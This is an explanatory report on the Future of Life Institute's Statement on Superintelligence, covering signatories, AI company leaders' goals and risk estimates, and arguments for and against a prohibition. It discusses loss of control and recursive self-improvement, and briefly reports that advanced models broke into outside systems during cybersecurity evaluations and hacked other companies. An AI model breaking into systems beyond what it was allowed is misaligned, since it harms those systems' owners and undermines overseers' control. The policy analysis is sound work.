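# AI companies and the Statement on Superintelligence: stated goals, missing signatures and later calls to slow down

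## What the Statement asks and who at AI companies signed it

The Statement on Superintelligence is a thirty-word open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. By June 2026 it had more than 134,000 signatures. No leader of a major US AI company had signed it, although several of those companies have made superintelligence their goal.

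The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It lobbies on policy, makes educational material and gives grants. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was FLI's president when the Statement came out and now chairs the institute.

Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually considered the stage before it, is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little human involvement. Because of it, some researchers think the step from AGI to superintelligence could be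 short. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reported that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion".

Companies and reporters use "superintelligence" and "AGI" loosely. O'Brien (2025) pointed out for the Associated Press, in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, that some people call superintelligence what others call AGI. Even FLI was inconsistent. Its launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the Statement's preamble uses "essentially all". A system that beat everyone at most tasks but failed at a fair number of others would count as superintelligent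 only under the press release's wording.

### The demand and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be built safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in". According to the preamble, AI tools may bring health and prosperity, but many leading AI companies also have the stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade. The preamble lists concerns this goal has raised, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction.

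The Statement does not specify who would impose the prohibition, how to measure scientific consensus, how much public support would be enough, or when ordinary AI research would become development of superintelligence. FLI seems to have accepted this vagueness in order to build a broad coalition. The Statement's purpose, according to its preamble, is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that each of them knows the others do too.

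Signatories read the Statement in different ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers see as having a significant chance of causing human extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* to mean roughly that nobody should be allowed, under anything like present conditions, to do something with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. He added that people could agree with this without asking for any particular policy in the short term. In the quotations that Hardin collected for the launch, Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari thought there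 was no need to build it at all.

FLI released a poll of US adults on the same day. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and a further 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controllable. (Transformer is an AI newsletter that disclosed that its publisher receives FLI money.) FLI added the two together and reported 64%. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which appears to rest on the 5% who favoured unregulated development. That 95% would include people who want superintelligence soon with some rules, so 64% is the better figure. It is still a clear majority, and it suggests that public buy-in did not exist in October 2025.

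### The launch

The Statement launched on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg reported it early that morning in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). FLI's own pages give different dates. Its press release is now dated 27 March 2026, and its list of open letters dates the Statement to 22 September 2025.

The press release named a few dozen people and mentioned "hundreds of others". Anyone could sign the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports more than 15,000 signatures by that evening and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. The institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* put the figure at over 120,000 in early December. The institute's latest available count, from June 2026, is 134,015.

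Anyone could sign the Statement, so the total number of signatures mostly reflects how widely it circulated. The mix of well-known signatories is more informative. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, signed alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

### Who signed at the companies

Tegmark told the Associated Press that he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers and had not expected them to sign. According to O'Brien's report, he said the executives are stuck in a race to the bottom and "just feel an irresistible pressure to keep going" so that a rival does not overtake them. He therefore wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. This is one campaigner's guess at other people's motives, and none of the executives confirmed it at the time. But his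 account does show what FLI thought the letter was for. If he was right, the letter was more likely to move the US government than the chief executives.

FLI had some reason for low expectations, because no major company had paused after it organised a letter in March 2023 asking for a temporary pause in training more powerful models.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted the signatories at eight companies:

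| Company | Current staff who signed | Leaders who signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 6 | None |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | None |
| OpenAI | 4 | None |
| Meta | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |
| DeepSeek | None | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | None |
| Z.ai | None listed apart from the chief executive | Zhang Peng, chief executive |

That makes fifteen employees at three companies with thousands of staff. FLI could presumably count only people whose employer it could identify, so the true number may be a little higher. FLI's October newsletter listed Meta among the companies whose researchers had signed, but a few weeks later the count for Meta was zero. The table covers only current staff, so the signers had most likely left, though an error in the newsletter or the table could also explain the difference.

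The number of signatories seems to have changed little afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on company safety practices with evidence up to 3 June 2026, repeats every earlier figure and adds the French company Mistral, which has no signatories. The figures could be identical because nobody joined or withdrew, because as many people joined as withdrew, or because the institute reused the old figures without recounting.

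FLI is also an interested party. It organised the letter and counts endorsement of it among the 37 indicators in its Index, on the grounds that a signature "publicly commits organizations and individuals to restraint", especially when it comes from leadership. An outside panel does the grading, and the signature appears to have had little effect on the grades. Z.ai got a D for information sharing, the part of the Index that includes this indicator, while Anthropic got a B+.

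### The exception: Zhang Peng

Z.ai, which much of the press still calls Zhipu AI, is a Chinese developer best known for its GLM series of language models. Zhang was the only head of a company on FLI's list to sign. (FLI's newsletter also names Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, as an executive who signed, but FLI does not grade any company of his.)

Zhang does not appear to have explained his signature in public. The closest clue is from three weeks before the launch, when, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025), he said that superintelligence was too vague a concept to pin to a timeline, and that what might arrive by 2030 would probably surpass humans only in some respects. Such a system would not be superintelligence by the Statement's definition. He may have signed because he thought superintelligence in that sense was far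 off, so he would give up little by agreeing not to build it yet. He may also have been sincerely worried about safety, and both could be true.

In July 2026, after Zhang signed the Statement, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, sent staff a memo that put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the memo's four technical priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". Self-training, taken far enough, is close to recursive self-improvement. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* quotes Tang as writing, "Anything short of the summit is failure." The memo does not strictly contradict the signature, because Tang was not the signatory and the memo concerns AGI rather than superintelligence. Still, the signature did not visibly slow the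 company down. The Index panel also gave Z.ai an F for existential safety, below the D+ it gave Anthropic and OpenAI, where no leader signed.

### Silence, and a legal dispute

The companies mostly met the launch with silence. NBC News asked several of them for comment and got no prompt reply.

OpenAI had a particular quarrel with FLI at the time. Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI after falling out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suing the company over its conversion from a charity into a for-profit business. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents) to outside groups that had criticised it, including FLI. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven such groups had received them. The groups said the demands were far too broad and were meant to intimidate them. The founder of the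 Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him. He said the company instead asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner group and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoena to Encode, another of the groups, in a post quoted in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). He wrote that Encode had backed Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its own funding, which "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI has separately accused Musk of running a smear campaign against it through intermediaries. Kwon's argument does not automatically apply to FLI. FLI did have one well-known link to Musk, the most prominent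 signatory of its 2023 letter. That link is enough to explain why OpenAI's lawyers were curious, but it does not show that Musk was directing FLI or settle whether such broad requests were fair.

The trial didn't settle these questions either. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims, finding that he had filed them too late, Semafor reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

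The subpoenas went out before the Statement, so they cannot have been a response to it. The dispute may have made OpenAI's leaders less inclined to sign an FLI letter, but the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not sign either. Neither did Musk, who ran xAI and was on the other side of the lawsuit.

### Reading a missing signature

Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of the US developers, so their missing signatures can't be explained by their not knowing about the Statement or not having the chance to sign. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral may not have known about it, because Tegmark mentioned writing only to US developers.

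A missing signature is also weak evidence of what a person believes. A leader might think superintelligence is safe enough to build now. Another might share the fear but reject the remedy, perhaps because the text is too vague to enforce or because a rival would carry on regardless. Some may also have held back for political reasons. Transformer noted that in the week before the launch, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about AI risks, so signing would have carried a political risk in Washington. Ordinary employees face a more direct risk, since signing means opposing their employer's main project under their own name. Fifteen signatures are therefore only a minimum for how many staff agreed with the Statement, and the true number is probably much higher.

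A missing signature shows only that the leader did not make this particular public commitment when asked. The leader may still support some restraint. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause, all on condition that competitors stopped too. FLI still counted no signatories among the leaders of those three companies.

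## The supporters' case: company leaders have named both the goal and the danger

Supporters of the Statement do not have to guess what a missing signature means. They can argue from what company leaders had already said in public. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The companies say they are building superintelligence.
2. Their leaders have said that it could end humanity.
3. The Statement asks only that they wait until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it.
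4. So, by their own words, the leaders should sign.

The argument is stronger against some leaders than others. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that his company is building superintelligence and that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta prominently announced the same goal but mentioned only unspecified "safety concerns". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have warned of catastrophe, but they mostly use terms other than "superintelligence" for what they are building.

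### The stated goal

Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in a memo on 30 June 2025 that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that he would do what it took for Meta to lead. Fortune (2025) published the whole memo. He moved all the teams that build Meta's large models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI. He also named eleven new researchers, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Meta had put $14.3 billion into Scale AI as part of the deal to hire Wang, and it planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion on data centres that year.

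A month later, in Meta's short public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg described superintelligence as "now in sight" rather than "coming into sight". He wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly for now.

It is less clear that Meta uses "superintelligence" in the same sense as the Statement. Fortune described the term as AI that exceeds human level at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025) described it as systems that do tasks "as well as or even better than humans", which would include AGI. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps people reach their own goals, may also be milder than what the Statement refers to.

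OpenAI's goal is easier to establish. In an early January 2025 blog post, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That June, he went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company".

In September 2025, a month before the Statement, Altman also told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) also quotes him as saying that AI making scientific discoveries beyond the reach of unaided humans would "start to feel like" superintelligence. That is a lower threshold than the Statement's, since a system could make such discoveries and still be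 worse than people at many other tasks.

On 28 October 2025, six days after the Statement came out, OpenAI announced two research targets in a livestream. The Decoder reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI might totally fail. Pachocki also said that AI systems "may be less than a decade away from superintelligence", according to ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*.

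These targets matter because an automated AI researcher would bring recursive self-improvement much closer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern target. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes the company's definition of an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that it was making "strong progress" towards its March 2028 target. So in the year after the Statement, the company kept pursuing the goal and appeared to be on schedule.

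For xAI, the evidence is mostly Musk's forecasts. In *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, published in TIME, Pillay quotes him in February 2025 as expecting AI "smarter than all humans combined" around 2029 or 2030. Pillay also reports that Musk, like Altman, expected his own company's systems to match or beat people at most cognitive work within four years. A forecast is not quite a goal, but the difference is small when the forecaster runs a company that is trying to build what he predicts.

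Google DeepMind and Anthropic are more careful with the word "superintelligence". Google DeepMind talks about AGI, and its co-founder Shane Legg has the title of chief AGI scientist. Anthropic prefers "powerful AI". In the remarks that Pillay collected, Amodei compared the AI of 2030 to "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people". Taken literally, this is not what the Statement would prohibit, because highly intelligent people are not superintelligent. But a country of them working on every subject at once would probably outperform any human at most things, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei expected AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. The two companies seem to differ from OpenAI more in the words they use than in what they are trying to build. Still, their leaders could accurately say that they have not announced superintelligence as their goal the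 way Altman and Zuckerberg have.

### The stated danger

Altman wrote the most quoted warning in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. In a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called building superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's survival. He was ranking threats by severity rather than likelihood. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

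He thought a superhuman system was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than malice. It would do so while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to washing one's hands, which people do without any ill will towards the bacteria.

Altman still seems to hold this view, at least broadly. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, keeps a dated collection of leaders' remarks. According to that collection, he was asked in October 2025, the month of the Statement, whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence, and he answered "Yes". He was more reassuring in the Die Welt interview, where he said he did not think AI would treat humans like ants, though he added that even a tool with no intentions could have consequences that nobody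 understands.

Some of his other remarks deserve less weight. He once said AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin (2023) described this as at least partly a joke. His remark about "lights out for all of us" described the worst case, and he gave no probability for it.

Amodei and Musk have given numbers. People often quote these side by side as though they measured the same thing, but they do not:

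| Leader | Date | Estimate | What it refers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation |
| Musk | February 2025 | 20% | "Annihilation", with a good outcome taking up the other 80% |
| Musk | March 2025 | 20%, "maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilating humanity, within 5 to 10 years |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

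Musk's figures are about humanity's destruction, while Amodei's could also cover disasters that most people would survive, such as a collapse of civilisation or a permanent dictatorship. Only Musk's March 2025 figure has a time limit, which he gave because Senator Ted Cruz asked for one.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a round-up from September 2026, warns that "doom" can mean extinction, civilisational collapse or a loss of human control, depending on the speaker. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, whose recent estimate was 10–20%, saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". So the change in Amodei's estimate from 10–25% to 25% probably does not mean much.

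Supporters have used these remarks effectively, because a company can hardly dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist. In his comment on signing, Stuart Russell relied on the developers' belief that the technology could cause human extinction, not on an estimate of his own, and asked whether safety measures were "too much to ask". In the launch material that Hardin collected, another signatory, Mark Beall, pointed to "tech leaders" who build doomsday bunkers.

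Russell's wording slightly overstates what the company leaders have said. His reference to extinction is fair to Musk, but less so to Amodei, whose numbers are not specifically about extinction, and it does not fit Zuckerberg at all. The argument can still hold, because a one-in-four chance of a civilisation-scale disaster would seem to be reason enough to wait, even if many people would survive it.

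Short quotations in collections like ControlAI's can also lose their context. In March 2025, three months before he took over Meta Superintelligence Labs, Wang wrote that "omnicide is the worst foreseeable outcome". He was describing a "Superintelligence Manhattan Project", which he expected to lead to extreme escalation. Someone could object to that way of pursuing superintelligence while running a commercial lab. A statement by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is harder to discount. "Until we can prove unequivocally that it is [safe], we shouldn't be inventing it," he said in April 2024. This is very close to the Statement's first condition, and possibly stricter, since it requires proof rather than scientific consensus.

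### Warnings and restrictions

If the leaders believe their own warnings, one might expect them to support limits on AI development. Two earlier public statements give some idea of whether they support such limits.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, but Altman did not. He complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance" about where to pause, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. His objection to the details did not rule out a better-designed pause.

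Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, but nobody from Meta did. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, noted that business leaders at the forefront of AI were among those giving the warning.

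The Center for AI Safety later described the Statement on Superintelligence as building on its own 2023 statement. The two share a concern, but a company leader could sign the 2023 statement without changing how they ran their company, while signing the Statement on Superintelligence would mean supporting a law against their company's main project.

More recently, on 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These measures may well make AI development safer, but a company could adopt all of them and still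 build superintelligence as fast as it liked.

Most of the leaders have endorsed warnings and voluntary safeguards but not limits on what they may build, although by mid-2026 some supported slowing down together with their rivals. This pattern comes from only a handful of people and documents, and the documents differ in more than one way. For instance, a person could consistently accept a six-month pause and reject an open-ended prohibition.

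Musk is an exception to the pattern because he signed the pause letter, which asked for a real restriction, but not the Statement. A cynical explanation is that the 2023 pause would mainly have held back OpenAI, which was in the lead, while Musk was preparing to launch xAI. By October 2025 he had a frontier company of his own to lose. A kinder explanation is that he tried to slow things down, saw that nobody stopped, and decided he would rather take part than watch. Both explanations fit what he did, and we can't tell from his signatures which is right.

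In February 2026, according to ControlAI's collection, Musk said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over something vastly more intelligent than humans. If he is right, superintelligence can never satisfy the Statement's first condition, and the prohibition would be permanent. To a supporter of the Statement, this is an excellent reason for Musk to sign, but because he owns xAI, a permanent prohibition is presumably also a good reason for him not to.

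### The argument from professed values

In early 2026, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, made the supporters' argument most directly. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* says that Musk and Hassabis had both said they would slow down if they could, and that Amodei had said he wished "we had more time". According to the post, there is "not much daylight" between these remarks and the Statement, and employees should press their leaders to sign. If enough leaders did, each would find it harder to say that coordination will never happen.

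The author was not sure that the three men meant it. The author complains that they rarely bring the subject up and, when they do, insist that coordination is impossible, "which is an awfully convenient belief" for people whose fortunes and status depend on carrying on. The author thinks Altman and Zuckerberg should sign too, but addressed the other three because they had expressed regret about the speed and looked easier to persuade. That choice is a little odd, since Altman has written about both the goal and the danger more plainly than anyone.

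The three remarks are further from support for a ban than the post suggests, especially Amodei's. The post gives all three in one sentence, without the questions that prompted them, and its wording for Amodei expresses a wish rather than an intention. In the TIME article, Amodei said that building too fast risks losing control of AI, but that "if we don't build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win". Someone who believes this may sincerely want to go slower and still oppose any ban that China might ignore.

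The Statement also asks for more than a slower pace, because it would give the public a say in whether superintelligence gets built at all. A leader could want five extra years for safety research and still think this decision belongs with experts or with the companies. Altman's plan in *The Gentle Singularity* is to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. That order fits the Statement, but he doesn't say who would certify that alignment was solved or what would stop a company that went ahead anyway. Hassabis may be closer to the Statement here. Pillay reports that he has called for new international institutions to monitor AI, and that he thinks the people leading the technology carry "probably too much" responsibility.

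One commenter on the LessWrong post worried instead that leaders who urged everyone to stop, but didn't intend to stop alone, would be called hypocrites. The commenter thought the Statement should say explicitly that any commitment applies only if the world coordinates, because fear of looking like hypocrites would otherwise put off some of the people whose support matters most.

This seems right. A prohibition would apply to everyone, so supporting one does not oblige a company to stop alone, just as someone can vote for a higher tax without paying it early. But FLI has made signing harder for the leaders. It treats a signature as a public commitment to restraint in its AI Safety Index, so a chief executive who signed and kept building could expect FLI and others to hold it against him.

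The reply that "our rivals would carry on" explains how someone who wants a collective halt can keep building until one arrives. But it is a weak reason not to sign if signing carries no duty to stop alone. A leader who still refuses must be worried about how the signature would look, or must not want this particular halt even if everyone joined in.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics doubt that the warnings are sincere. Saying that a product could end the world makes it sound very powerful, and worrying publicly about safety makes a company look more trustworthy. If leaders issue warnings for these reasons, the warnings are weak evidence of what the leaders believe.

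*The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter written in 2026 as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, makes a version of this charge against the company. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build the kind of AI it warns about. The unusual mix of signatories includes Max Tegmark of FLI; Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone; and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos.

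Tegmark's signature on the letter is compatible with the case for the Statement, though it may look awkward because that case relies on warnings like Anthropic's. The letter accuses Anthropic of acting against its own warnings, and a warning can be true even if it is also good for business.

The earliest warnings are hard to explain as marketing. ControlAI's collection includes Musk's guess, from October 2014, that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Altman published his post four months later, and neither of them ran an AI company at the time. Amodei said in 2017, years before Anthropic was founded, that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity.

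Their later remarks are harder to judge, because by then all three had investors and customers. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TIME that leaders' idealistic public statements often don't match the "hard-nosed business logic" behind their decisions. Commercial interest probably affects how often the leaders repeat their warnings, and to whom, but it is less likely to have produced the belief behind those warnings, which they held before they had anything to sell.

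## The case for building superintelligence without a ban

No major US company seems to have published a reply to the Statement, so the best evidence of why their leaders keep building despite their own warnings is what they wrote about their plans. OpenAI and Microsoft published plans on 6 November 2025, two weeks after the Statement's launch, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg set out his at length in the summer of 2026. None of them mentioned the Statement. The most detailed objections to a ban came from outside the companies, mainly from the policy analyst Dean Ball.

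### Learning safety by building

OpenAI accepts much of the supporters' premise. The company wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it treats the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic" and that "obviously, no one should deploy" such systems without being able to align and control them robustly.

OpenAI's argument for carrying on is that people learn to make a technology safe by working with it. It pointed to cybersecurity, which grew up with the internet and reduced the risk to a tolerable level without eliminating it. Ball made the same point more bluntly a month after the Statement, in a debate with Max Tegmark that Shapira hosted and transcribed in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. To find out whether superintelligence is safe, Ball said, "you have to build at least big parts of it." OpenAI also wanted frontier developers to agree on safety principles, share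 what they learn about new risks and find ways to reduce racing.

A long delay could also mean that some people die of diseases AI would have helped to cure. OpenAI expects AI to speed up drug development and to make significant discoveries from about 2028. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz goes further, in a manifesto that calls deaths AI could have prevented "a form of murder". But many of the benefits may not require superintelligence. Tegmark's favourite example in the debate was AlphaFold, which is superhuman at predicting how proteins fold but can't do other tasks.

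The main difference between OpenAI's position and the Statement is the stage at which the restriction applies. The Statement would prohibit developing superintelligence, whereas OpenAI's rule covers only deploying it, which usually means releasing it to users. Suppose a company trains a system that outperforms everyone at essentially everything, finds that it can't control the system, and keeps it in the lab. That company has followed OpenAI's rule and broken the Statement's. (OpenAI did not define "deploy". If the word also covers heavy use inside the company, the gap is smaller.)

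This matters if a system can do harm before its release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported in the summer of 2026 that advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. These models were not superintelligent, and the evaluations were about hacking, but the break-ins happened during testing, which a rule about deployment does not cover. Axios also reported that OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra, a then-unreleased model, with advances on ten major open problems in mathematics. If a company can make that much research progress with an unreleased model, it could get a long way into recursive self-improvement before it considered deployment.

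OpenAI left room for a broader restriction when it wrote that safety research could inform the decision on whether "the whole field should slow development" as systems approach recursive self-improvement. This position is much closer to the Statement, but OpenAI did not say who would decide or what evidence would be enough.

The practical advantage of a deployment rule is that a regulator can test a finished system, whereas nobody knows for certain before a training run whether it will produce superintelligence. The drawback is that the system already exists by the time the regulator tests it.

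### Building a different kind of superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Zuckerberg both say they want to build superintelligence, but a kind that avoids the worst dangers.

Microsoft could not pursue AGI under its earlier contract with OpenAI. After the companies renegotiated, Suleyman formed a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that work on particular problems, mostly specialise in one domain and have limited autonomy. His main example is medicine. He writes that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of the New England Journal of Medicine's case challenges, while human doctors solve at most about 20%.

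Suleyman writes that nobody he has met "has a reassuring answer" to how we could guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than us. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating whatever the consequences would be "a crazy suicide mission", and that developers will have to give up some capability to stay in control. Albergotti thinks the concern is genuine but also good business, since Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable.

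Such systems may be difficult to keep narrow. Suleyman said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* that "performance gains will come from recursive self-improvement" and that Microsoft was pursuing it too. A system that can do AI research well enough to improve itself is more than a medical tool, and its successors could be broader still.

Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" differs from other companies' plans mainly in who directs it. In Meta's July 2025 letter, he contrasted it with a future in which superintelligence automates all valuable work and people "live on a dole of its output". A year later, in the Wall Street Journal opinion piece *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg (2026) extended this to safety, calling for a "balance of power" as its foundation. He wrote that the question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have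 access to it" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026).

Zuckerberg explained his reasoning two weeks later in a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with superintelligent hacking abilities could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would find and fix the weak points. Zuckerberg doubts that any single system could be good to everybody, because people want conflicting things. He would rather have many systems, each serving its owner and keeping the others in check. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he worried more about centralisation than about "any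 of the specific risks others are talking about".

Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, whether the prohibition would cover these systems depends only on what they can do, not on their purpose, their owner or the people they serve.

| Planned system | Where it would outperform people | Would the prohibition cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's medical superintelligence | Diagnosis and clinical planning | No |
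| Several Microsoft systems for medicine, energy and other fields | A handful of specialised fields | No, unless together they covered essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Meta's personal agent, if it is mostly a very good assistant | Perhaps organising and coaching | No |
| Meta's personal superintelligence, as the 2026 essay describes it | Law, security, teaching, science, invention and AI research | Almost certainly |

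Suleyman could therefore probably sign the Statement without giving up his medical work. Zuckerberg could not sign it and also carry out the plan in his essay, unless he means much less by "superintelligence" than he implies, which is possible. Daly complained on his own website that Zuckerberg's essay uses the word more than fifty times without defining it. Tegmark joked in the debate that Zuckerberg almost made it sound as if superintelligence had something to do with Meta's glasses.

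Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power is serious, because a company or government with the only superintelligence might well dominate everyone else. But nobody would have one under a prohibition that everyone obeyed. His argument works better against a plan to let a single approved organisation build superintelligence.

This argument works less well against the fear that people will lose control of AI altogether. Competing systems can protect people from one another only if people control those systems. Zuckerberg answers that billions of people won't adopt agents they distrust, so if billions do adopt them, companies must have solved alignment. This doesn't follow, because widespread adoption would show that people trusted the agents but not that the trust was justified.

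He also writes that his balance of power could fail if a self-improving system learned to get 100 times more intelligence from the same computing power and ended up with more intelligence than everyone else combined. He wants companies to reserve most of their computing power for users' own goals, and to "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving system shows any sign of harmful behaviour. Yet he warns that delaying American model releases "even by a month" could put US leadership at risk, a worry that will make it hard for a company to stop and adjust.

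In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) report a reply from Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive. He noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable".

### Whether a ban would be worse than the risk

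When the Statement came out, Ball was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He had advised the Trump White House and helped write its AI Action Plan. Sriram Krishnan, who endorsed Ball's objections, was a senior White House policy adviser on AI. Neither spoke for a frontier company, although Ball later joined OpenAI.

In the argument that followed, which Mowshowitz recorded, Ball called the Statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any concrete version of it "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that without global coordination, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. He thought global coordination would be worse, because it would leave an organisation holding what Mowshowitz summarised as "essentially unchecked power".

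In the debate, Ball argued that somebody would still have to study whether superintelligence was safe, so governments would exempt an approved group from the ban. He said that group would then have a monopoly or become "a global governmental cartel of some kind". He most feared tyranny, with a small elite controlling AI and a large underclass having little say over their lives, and he thought licensing made this more likely.

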